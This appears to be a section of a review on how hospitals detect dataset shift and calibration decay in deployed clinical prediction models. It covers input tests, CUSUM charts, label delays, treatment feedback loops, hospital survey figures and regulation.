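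Weighting the old customers gave an average error of 0.01 when customers had really changed, but 0.16 when the records were faulty, which was worse than the 0.09 from assuming that the score had not changed. A second method, which assumes that only the records have changed, had an average error of 0.05 when the records were faulty and 0.41 when customers had really changed. When both happened together, each method did worse than assuming no change in the score. A hospital would have the same difficulty if recorded lactate levels fell, because its patients might be healthier or its software might be filling in missing results.

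### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated input monitoring using old records of 143,049 patients in general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network with 91 inputs predicted whether the patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the network's outputs. The researchers chose this combination because it did best on artificial changes.

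The detector found differences between age groups and between patients from different sources, such as nursing homes, but none between the sexes. It detected no shift when a model moved from academic to community hospitals, but it did detect one in the other direction. Among patients aged 65 or over, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05.

At one hospital, the detector picked up changes in the numbers of two kinds of blood test: BNP, which helps diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps rule out blood clots. The changes came in 2015 and 2018, though the article is inconsistent about which test changed in which year. They coincided with a fall of 0.12 in the AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases. The article's error margins come from five training runs with different random starting values. They leave out chance differences between patients,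 so the falls in small groups are less certain than they look.

Two other hospitals switched to a high-sensitivity troponin test in February 2015. Finlayson and colleagues warn about this kind of change, but the detector found no shift. The model may have made little use of troponin, or the detector may have missed the change.

Subasri and colleagues also simulated retraining the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. They report that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. That is hard to believe, because the AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Retraining also needs outcomes, so it has to wait for them even when the alarm comes early. The best version used data from the previous 60 days to allow for this delay.

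The study provides evidence that some detectable shifts in hospital data go with worse predictions. However, the researchers could tell that these shifts were harmful only by checking the patients' outcomes. A hospital that detected the same shift in real time would not yet have those outcomes, so it could not tell whether the shift was harmful.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a change in chest X-rays that radiologists also noticed. In March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs suddenly became frequent, while fewer patients came in with other illnesses. The study used 239,235 X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto, and a neural network that detects 14 findings.

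The network's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed about the same through the first wave of COVID-19. An MMD test on a combination of the images and the network's outputs detected the start and end of the wave, though with a delay.

The stable average hid some changes. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but the results for individual findings moved more, some up and some down. The average also covered only the findings the network was built to recognise, which did not include COVID-19. The labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and that program could become less accurate when the reports change.

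Even with correct labels, a hospital can misjudge how often alerts are wrong if it checks the wrong mix of patients. In an example based on one by Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month, to match its patients. It finds 7 wrong alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If its patients shift to 90% women but the sample stays the same, the hospital still measures 9%, while about 19% of all alerts are wrong. An input test would show that the sample no longer matches the patients.

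The input tests had weaknesses too. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed an extra 30%. Kore and colleagues could not fully explain the difference, and they worry that such tests may protect some groups of patients better than others. The test detected an increase in male patients only when it reached 40%. With 500 images it didn't detect even that, and a small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

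Kore and colleagues argue that an alarm should prompt a hospital to re-evaluate its model, even if performance looks stable. That is reasonable for an event like COVID-19. But re-evaluating after every detectable change requires staff, and the study doesn't show how often these re-evaluations would uncover a real problem.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested directly whether alarms respond to harm. They used two public networks that read chest X-rays, each of which turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers and computes its outputs as weighted sums of them. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in these sums. For example, if an output is 2a + b, adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b leaves it the same. The researchers made six large changes that left every output the same. A monitor on the internal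 numbers raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

They also altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them. The monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the one on the outputs did so in 52%. The lower figure isn't necessarily worse, since many of the alterations did little harm.

The best warning sign depended on which performance measure got worse. The shift in the average predicted probability best predicted increases in the Brier score, the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes. For unfamiliar kinds of alteration, estimates of the damage based on this shift had less than half the average error of assuming typical damage every time. But for losses in AUROC, the shift was a worse guide than that assumption, and a measure based on the internal numbers did best.

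The two original networks were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum the researchers had set in advance. They repeated the experiment with two somewhat better networks and again found that only the monitor on the internal numbers responded to changes that didn't affect the outputs. They then deliberately shifted the outputs in six ways that made the Brier score worse. The monitor on the internal numbers missed all six shifts, while the monitor on the outputs detected the four larger ones. A hospital can't treat the more sensitive monitor as the safer choice, because it can raise false alarms and still miss a harmful change. The changes were artificial, and Badea and colleagues make no claim about how common each kind of change is in hospitals.

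### Choosing the reference period and the window

The result of an input test also depends on which periods the hospital compares. If it compares each month with the one before, it can miss a slow change. A rise of half a percentage point a month is too small to detect at most hospitals, but it adds up to six points in a year. Comparing each month with a fixed reference, such as the training data, can detect the change once it has grown large enough, but it can also produce an alarm every winter when flu patients arrive. Comparing each month with the same month of an earlier year avoids these winter alarms, if the hospital has the data.

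A short window can reveal a brief change but contains fewer patients. In Toronto, the detector showed no overall shift between earlier years and the pandemic period, but with a 14-day window it showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. In Mississauga, the researchers drew 500 images from each 30-day period and lengthened the period when too few patients came in, so the test became slower when the pandemic cut the number of X-rays.

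Control charts, which Kassakian's team used to monitor how often rules fired, can also monitor input data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 60 days of monitoring with 100 images a day. The method could detect a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays, or from one hospital database to another. Both changes are much more drastic than a gradual change in one hospital's patients.

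### Operational telemetry

Operational telemetry consists of routine signals about the flow of data, such as missing inputs and delays. Monitoring it takes fewer resources than comparing patients statistically, and the results are often easier to interpret. If 60% of patients normally have a lactate result within six hours of arrival and today none do, the laboratory feed has almost certainly failed.

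A limit on plausible values could catch lactate results in the wrong unit. Checking prescriptions against a list of known drug codes could have exposed the fault in Boston's amiodarone rule soon after November 2009, when an unfamiliar code began to appear. These simple checks work equally well for rules and models, since both depend on the same data.

Telemetry can also help estimate how much a fault worsens the model's predictions. Leest and colleagues recommend reproducing a known fault in old data. If the lactate feed fails for half of the patients, the hospital can replace half of last year's lactate results with the value that the software fills in, then count how many cases of sepsis the model would have missed. The hospital already knows last year's outcomes, so it doesn't have to wait for new ones. In tests with real data and simulated faults, Leest and colleagues generally got better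 estimates when they accounted separately for faulty records and changes in the population.

The link between telemetry and accuracy in live hospital use is less well established, because the association Kopanitsa found comes from a single study. Telemetry would also have missed the new culture policy at the invented hospital, because every order was real and arrived on time.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring, most of them from outside health care. They warn that checking speed and error messages is not enough to reveal worsening predictions. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live use.

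## How can accuracy be tracked when outcomes come late and treatment changes them?

To find out whether a model's predictions are still right, a hospital has to compare them with outcomes, whatever its input tests show. The simplest comparison is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the sum of all patients' predicted risks. If a model predicts a 7% risk of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients and 84 develop it, the ratio is 84 / 70 = 1.2, so the model predicted too few cases.

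A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the predictions are right. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a risk of 5% and another 100 a risk of 20%, while the true rates are 10% and 15%. The model predicts 25 cases and 25 occur, so the ratio is 1. The calibration slope would show the error, because the predictions are too extreme.

The ratio can also change when only the mix of patients changes. Intensive care units use it to compare their death rates. *Performance of prognostic models in critically ill cancer patients* reports that general models underestimate the risk of death for cancer patients, so units with more of them get higher ratios. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for patients without cancer, but predicts 30% for cancer patients, of whom 45% die. The ratio is 1.07 in a unit where 5% of patients have cancer and 1.33 in a unit where 40% do. A single unit's ratio would also rise if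 its share of cancer patients grew.

### Moving windows

To track changes over time, a hospital can recalculate the ratio or the calibration slope over a moving window, such as the latest three months. In the earlier example, 200 patients a month have a predicted risk of 7%, and their true rate rises to 8.75%. Three months after the rise, a three-month window gives an average ratio of 1.25, but it contains only 42 expected cases, and chance alone can move the ratio by 0.29 in either direction. In a twelve-month window, chance can move the ratio by only 0.15, but nine of the months date from before the rise, so the ratio averages just 1.06. Neither window is likely to reveal the change at that point.

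*Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating* (Davis et al., 2020) presents a detector that adjusts its data window automatically. The detector maintains a calibration curve, which relates predicted risks to observed frequencies, and corrects it slightly after every new outcome. Each patient's error is the gap between their predicted risk and the curve's value at that risk. The window grows as long as its older and newer errors have similar averages. When the newer errors are clearly larger, the detector raises an alarm and discards the older data.

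The detector found calibration drift in simulated and real data. In the simulations, most of the data left in the window came from after the change, so a hospital could use them to update the model. The method needs a steady supply of outcomes and treats every recorded outcome as a fair test of the prediction.

### Cumulative sums

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes how hospitals can adapt the quality-control charts they already use. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is suited to detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up evidence from month to month.

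In the same example, the model predicts 14 cases a month. Each month, the hospital subtracts 16 (the expected 14 plus an allowance of 2 for ordinary variation) from the number of cases and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the hospital sets it to zero so that a run of months with few cases can't hide a later rise. The hospital investigates if the total reaches 14. In the table, the true rate rises after month 3.

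| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 13 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 19 | 17 | 21 |
| Cases minus 16 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 16 |

The alarm comes in month 11, eight months after the rise, though no single month's count was unusual. With these settings, the chart takes about nine months on average to detect such a rise, and if nothing changes it gives a false alarm roughly once in 20 years. A second chart, with the signs reversed, would signal when there are too few cases.

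### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If a hospital tests its accumulating data at the 5% level on ten evenly spaced occasions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If it never stops testing, a false alarm is eventually certain. An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit, however often the hospital looks.

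One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is 14% rather than the predicted 7%. The money doubles with every patient who develops sepsis (0.14 / 0.07) and shrinks to 92.5% of its value with every patient who doesn't (0.86 / 0.93). If the model is right, each dollar bet returns $1 on average (0.07 × 2 + 0.93 × 0.925 = 1), so the game is fair and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check the balance after every patient and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the model's life.

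If the true rate is 14% from the start, the alarm typically comes after about 100 patients. But if it is 8.75%, the gambler tends to lose money and the test will probably miss the error, so a hospital that wants to detect small changes has to place smaller bets. The test is also slow to detect changes that come late. After 1,000 patients for whom the model was right, almost nothing is left of the dollar, and it takes more than 800 patients at the higher rate just to win it back. The CUSUM avoids this by never falling below zero, but it will eventually produce a false alarm.

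### A few true labels and many predicted ones

Outcome labels can be expensive, for example when a clinician has to read each patient's chart. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many that a second program predicts.

Suppose the second program reads 1,500 charts, and by its labels the risk model was wrong about 8% of the patients. Clinicians review another 100 charts chosen at random. For those patients, the error rate is 7% by the program's labels but 11% by the clinicians'. The program's labels put the error rate 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the 1,500 is 8 + (11 − 7) = 12%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the program's labels are bad, but it is more precise if they are good. The method uses earlier data to decide how much weight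 to give the program's labels, then applies an anytime-valid test to the average error since monitoring began.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, each step supplied one true label and 15 predicted ones. When they gradually added noise to photographs, a classifier's average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a test that used only the true labels. When a language model answered questions, its error passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only true labels did so at about step 530. These gains are modest, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital.

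The method makes no assumption about the quality of the second program, but it needs an error measure with fixed limits and, at every step, some true labels from a random sample of current cases. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on clinical risk models, where a random sample is often the hardest thing to get.

### Late, missing and redefined labels

How long a hospital must wait for a label depends mainly on the outcome.

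| Outcome | When the label is complete |
|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | after one day |
| Sepsis, identified from diagnosis codes | after discharge, when staff have coded the stay |
| Death within 30 days | after 30 days |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge | 30 days after discharge |
| Heart attack within ten years | after ten years |

Checking a model against outcomes as they come in can give a misleading result, because the hospital may learn of a death the same day but can't confirm 30-day survival until day 30. Suppose a model correctly predicts 14 deaths among 200 patients, and seven of those deaths occur in the first ten days. If the hospital counts everyone else as a survivor on day ten, the death rate is 3.5%, half the predicted 7%. If it counts only patients whose 30-day outcome is known, the rate is 100%. The hospital has to wait until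 the whole group has reached day 30 to make a fair comparison.

In their article on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking an earlier outcome. A hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival could check how well the predictions rank patients by 5-day survival. The earlier outcome doesn't need to meet the strict standards of a drug trial, because a false alarm is much less serious here, but it could miss a change that affects only later deaths.

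Some outcomes are never recorded because doctors test only some patients for a disease. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a disease that only a test can confirm. Doctors test the 300 who look sickest and find 60 cases. The other 40 cases are among the 700 untested patients, and nobody records them. The rate among tested patients is 20%, so the model seems to predict half as many cases as it should. If the hospital counts untested patients as healthy, the rate is 6%, and the model seems to predict too many.

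Testing habits can also change. If doctors start to test 600 of the 1,000 patients and find 84 cases, the rate becomes 14% among tested patients and 8.4% among all patients, though the patients and the model haven't changed. Statisticians call this verification bias. A hospital can correct for it by also testing a random sample of the remaining patients, if the test is safe and cheap enough.

A new definition of the outcome can look like model decay. When Medicare's new sepsis codes raised recorded cases of severe sepsis 2.8-fold, a model's observed-to-expected ratio would have risen almost immediately from 1 to about 2.8. Any of the charts above would have raised an alarm, but none could have shown whether the patients or the coding had changed. Clinicians could check by applying one fixed definition to a sample of patient records from before and after the change. Labels based on laboratory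 values, like those for the German kidney-injury models, largely avoid this problem.

The model can even influence its own labels. A doctor who has seen a sepsis alert may be more likely to write "sepsis" in the chart. Feng and colleagues cite a project to update a model for delirium, a state of confusion that staff diagnose partly by judgement. The project could not let its assessors see the model's predictions.

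### When a useful model seems to fail

Labels can mislead even when they are complete, prompt and consistent, because staff act on the predictions and can change the outcomes. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that a model will appear to degrade faster when it and the treatment it prompts work better.

Suppose a sepsis model correctly estimates a 30% risk for 100 patients a month, above its alert threshold of 15%. Once the alerts go live, doctors treat these patients early, and only 12 develop sepsis. Monitoring now shows 12 observed cases against 30 predicted, a ratio of 0.4, so the model appears to overpredict badly. The hospital retrains the model on the new data, and its estimate for such patients falls to 12%. That is below the threshold, so the alerts and the early treatment stop, and the risk goes back to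 30%.

| Stage | Predicted risk | Alert and early treatment | Cases per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 30% | no | 30 |
| After launch | 30% | yes | 12 |
| After retraining | 12% | no | 30 |
| After a second retraining | 30% | yes | 12 |

The hospital now has 18 more cases a month because it tried to fix a model that was working. If it retrains the model regularly, the predicted risk may alternate between 30% and 12% indefinitely. Both figures are correct, since the risk is 30% without early treatment and 12% with it. Doctors need to know the risk without early treatment to decide whom to treat.

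Discrimination also seems to fail. If the hospital has another 900 patients with a 5% risk, a yes-or-no alert for the 100 high-risk patients has an AUROC of 0.66 before launch. Early treatment lowers the AUROC to 0.56 because the flagged patients now do nearly as well as everyone else.

This is a realistic worry for sepsis. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that studies have linked to earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths in hospital. TREWS estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care alone, so each case that doctors prevent after an alert would make it look less accurate.

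In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) used about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two health systems to simulate how acting on a model's predictions changes the data later used to retrain it. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. They set each model to catch 90% of cases and measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it left unflagged. After one retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9 to 39 percentage points.

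A new model for predicting death also lost 8 to 15 points of specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury, because treatment prompted by the kidney model had altered the data. A hospital that checks each model separately could easily miss the cause. The study simulated the treatment effects, so these figures show how large the problem could become but don't measure its current size in hospitals.

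A rule faces part of the same problem. If a rule flags the same 100 patients, the share of its alerts followed by sepsis also falls from 30% to 12%, and a committee might wrongly retire it. But the misleading outcomes don't change the rule's threshold unless people decide to change it.

### When a harmful prediction comes true

Treatment can also make a wrong prediction look correct. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support for that reason, the patient dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct. Nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

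*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might offer this scarce treatment only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Suppose a model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and only 3% survive. With better machines, 25% might now survive on ECMO, but the hospital will never see that. Its data suggest that the prediction was slightly too high, and retraining would lower it further.

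A prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also applies the term to cases in which the patient would have died anyway. The records look the same whether or not the prediction changed the outcome, so doctors can't tell which deaths they could have avoided.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such harm can even raise the AUROC. In their example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival from tumour growth and then treats only those with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from exactly the patients it helps.

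In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without treatment. For fast tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. If the two groups are the same size, the AUROC is 0.60 when everyone is treated. When patients with fast tumours are no longer treated, it rises to 0.71 because more of the patients with a poor prediction die, and the centre's monitoring reports show this as an improvement in the model.

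Whether a rise in the AUROC is good or bad news depends on what the hospital did before and on whom it now treats. For a simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out all the combinations:

| Before the model | With the model, the hospital treats | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| treated everyone | patients with a good outlook | harm | benefit |
| treated no one | patients with a good outlook | benefit | harm |
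| treated everyone | patients at high risk | benefit | harm |
| treated no one | patients at high risk | harm | benefit |

The sepsis example is in the last row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. The table applies only if the model sorts patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated both the same way, and the mix of patients hasn't changed. Few hospitals meet these conditions, and a falling AUROC can still mean ordinary model decay.

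Calibration doesn't solve the problem. Under the same conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment made no difference to the outcome. They call such a model useless for decisions, which goes a little too far, because a model that spares patients an ineffective treatment and its side effects would be valuable and stay calibrated. But if a model is supposed to prevent the outcome it predicts, perfect calibration after launch is a reason to check whether anyone is acting on its predictions.

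### Monitoring only untreated patients

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that the data a hospital needs depend on the question it is asking. Routine records can show how often patients with a predicted risk of 30% develop sepsis under current care. To learn how often they would develop it without an alert, the hospital needs either an experiment or assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat.

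The easiest approach is to look only at patients who didn't get the extra treatment, because it can't have changed their outcomes. Most of them will have low predicted risks, so their overall AUROC or error rate is a poor measure of the model's performance. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues instead compare outcomes with predictions at each level of risk, and show that this works under either of two assumptions.

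One assumption is that doctors' choices depend only on the prediction and on other recorded facts that the analysis takes into account. Then, if the model is accurate, untreated patients with a 30% prediction should develop sepsis 30% of the time. A weaker assumption is that the gap between the true risk and the sepsis rate among untreated patients stays the same. For example, doctors may leave untreated the patients who look well, so that only 22% of them develop sepsis when the true risk is 30%. If the true risk rises to 38%, the rate among untreated patients rises to 30%, and the hospital sees the full increase.

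That gap could easily shift, because doctors who suspect the model has decayed may rely more on their own judgement. When Feng and colleagues simulated such a shift at the same moment as the decay, the chance of detecting the decay dropped by 30%. They consider this timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model failed.

Too much trust in the model can also slow detection. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This made detection much slower if the risk had changed mainly for high-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated, but it made little difference if the risk had changed as much for low-risk patients.

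The researchers also tried the method on old records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. A CUSUM on the untreated patients raised an alarm in late 2020 and placed the change around May. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave these drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and how healthy they were. The alarm could not show which of these was responsible. The researchers also assumed that doctors' treatment choices depended only on the model's prediction.

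### Modelling the treatment

Lenert and colleagues recommend including treatment in the model, so that it predicts the outcome with and without treatment. In the sepsis example, it would predict a risk of 30% without early treatment and 12% with it. The monitor could then compare each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment they received, and retraining wouldn't confuse the two risks.

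Both figures are hard to estimate from ordinary records. A common method gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. If doctors treat 80 of 100 similar patients, each of the other 20 counts as five. If doctors treat 98, each of the other two counts as 50, and a single unexpected outcome can change the estimate a lot. The weights are wrong if doctors based treatment on something that isn't in the record, such as how ill a patient looked. In continuous monitoring, the method's assumptions have to hold every month, even as doctors' trust in the model changes.

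*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a cruder fix, which is to give less weight during retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the ECMO loop. But it would also leave the model with less data to learn from, and uninfluenced outcomes will become rarer as hospitals use such models more widely.

### Withholding alerts at random

The most reliable way to learn the untreated risk is to hide the predictions for some randomly chosen patients. The hospital then doesn't have to know why doctors treat one patient and not another. Feng, Phillips and colleagues regard this as the best approach statistically but question whether it is ethical.

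In the sepsis example, if the hospital hides the alert for 10 of its 100 flagged patients each month, it needs about 150 outcomes, or 15 months, to distinguish a risk of 30% from one of 20%. If the alerts prevent 18 cases per 100 patients, hiding 150 of them leads to 27 extra cases of sepsis.

Withholding alerts is much easier to defend before launch, when nobody knows whether they will prevent anything. In a 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decides which clinicians see the predictions. The hospital then compares outcomes between the two groups' patients to learn whether the predictions help them, which no measure of accuracy can establish. Comparing patients before and after launch is less reliable, because other things in the hospital change at the same time.

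If the trial shows that the alerts help, the hospital will find it hard to justify hiding them. Once it stops hiding them, it has no comparison group and can't use the trial to detect a later decline in the risk model's accuracy. It then has to rely on untreated patients or a model of treatment, and both work worst when doctors treat nearly everyone the risk model flags.

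## Who watches deployed models, and what is done when one has decayed?

The best figures on how many hospitals check their models come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, which goes to every US hospital and is usually answered by the person who knows most about the hospital's software. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals in the journal *Health Affairs*. About 65% used predictive models, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy with local data and 44% for bias, according to MedTech Dive.

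The 2024 survey was the first to include a question about checks after deployment. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health IT office, gives the answers from hospitals that use predictive models. The last column shows what remains after the other answers are subtracted.

| Check | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know | None |
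|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | about 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | about 5% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after deployment | 58% | 20% | 18% | about 3% |

Very few hospitals reported doing no monitoring. Much more often, the person who knew most about the hospital's software did not know whether anyone monitored its models.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models run outside the record system. In this wider group, 53.3% monitored most or all of their models after deployment, and 32.6% did none of the three checks for most or all of them. A third analysis, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, reports a monitoring rate of 58.1%. All three analyses use the same survey answers, so their agreement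 is not independent confirmation.

Small and independent hospitals tend to monitor their models least. Among independent hospitals, 38% monitored all or most of their models, compared with 62% of hospitals in a larger system. The figure was 47% for critical access hospitals, which are small and remote. Nong told the University of Minnesota that such hospitals often buy off-the-shelf models built for patients who may differ greatly from their own. If so, some of the hospitals most exposed to dataset shift are also the least likely to check for it.

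Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences in size, ownership and region, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't answer because they had little to report.

### What counts as monitoring

The 2024 question was what share of a hospital's models had been evaluated with its own data for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The form had no definition of that phrase, so a hospital could tick "all models" if it ran a CUSUM on every model each month, or if an analyst had looked at each model once, three months after launch. A monthly count of alerts might also qualify.

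The form gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom a model classifies correctly, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model classifies correctly. Neither measure compares predicted risks with observed frequencies, so both can stay the same after a change in prevalence that makes every predicted risk too high.

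The American Hospital Association (2026) has since changed the wording to monitoring "of accuracy, bias or impact". The new form still has no question about how often or by what method a hospital checks, so its answers won't show whether a hospital monitors continuously or checked only once. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) used the 2025 survey to study adoption but did not analyse monitoring. They found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models inside or outside their record systems.

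### Someone has to own the model

In 2024, 74% of hospitals with predictive models said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter named four. The most common were a special committee for predictive models (66%) and department leaders (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, which have three lines of defence for their financial models: the staff who use them, a risk management team and internal auditors. The comparison is generous to hospitals, because each line in a bank has its own job, whereas four accountable groups in a hospital might each check the models or might each assume that another group is doing it.

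A written plan can prevent that. Suppose the hospital with the invented sepsis model names one sepsis physician as its owner, with the power to switch the alerts off. The plan could look like this:

| Check | Who does it | How often | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a lactate result within six hours (normally 60%) | IT staff | daily | fewer than 50% |
| Number of alerts | ward nurses' representative | weekly | a count outside the control limits |
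| Sepsis cases compared with predictions, on a CUSUM chart | data analyst | monthly | a running total of 14 |
| Calibration slope, overall and for men and women | data analyst | quarterly | a confidence interval that excludes 1 |

The daily check could lead to a repair the same afternoon, while the quarterly one might take a year to show a moderate change. Each trigger also needs a first step written next to it, so that staff act on an alarm instead of debating whether it matters.

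### Legal duties

In the United States, a developer's duties depend on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must work with medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must offer support or recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

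The last condition is easy for a lactate rule to meet, but much harder for a model with 66 inputs and many decision trees. The FDA revised its guidance on which tools qualify in January 2026, but the statute itself favours tools that a doctor can check by hand. The separate certification requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools ends in December 2026.

Makers of regulated devices normally need a new FDA review for a significant change. Since December 2022, the law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, the tests each must pass and their likely effects. A company could get permission in advance to refit its sepsis model every year, as long as each new version met the agreed standards. This removes a delay in correcting a decayed model, but somebody still has to notice the decay. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on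 how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but the request created no new duties.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

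### Why incident reports miss slow decay

The FDA also collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions linked to medical devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined the reports on AI devices that the agency authorised between 2010 and 2023. They concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for judging whether these devices are safe and effective.

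Incident reporting is especially poor at catching gradual decay, because a report describes an event. If a hospital sees three or four more sepsis cases a month than its model predicts, nobody can tell which patients are the extra ones, so there is no event to report. Incident reports can reveal a crash, a unit error or an absurd prediction, but a lack of reports is no evidence that a model's probabilities are still right.

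### Repairing the data and adjusting the output

When monitoring raises an alarm, the first thing to check is the data. Recalibrating a model to fit a faulty data feed makes its predictions wrong once the feed is fixed. Suppose a laboratory switches from reporting lactate in millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, and an analyst who doesn't know this corrects the inflated predictions by dividing the lactate weight by 9. The predictions look right again. But when the laboratory switches back, a patient with a lactate of 4 and a culture order gets a predicted risk of 7.4% instead of 40%.

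If the data are in order, the smallest change to the model is to adjust its intercept. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Otokiti, Ozoude and colleagues, 2023) lists this as the least complex kind of update. It corrects for a shift in prevalence, as when the constant in the sepsis formula changed from −4 to −4.75 because the outcome had become half as common.

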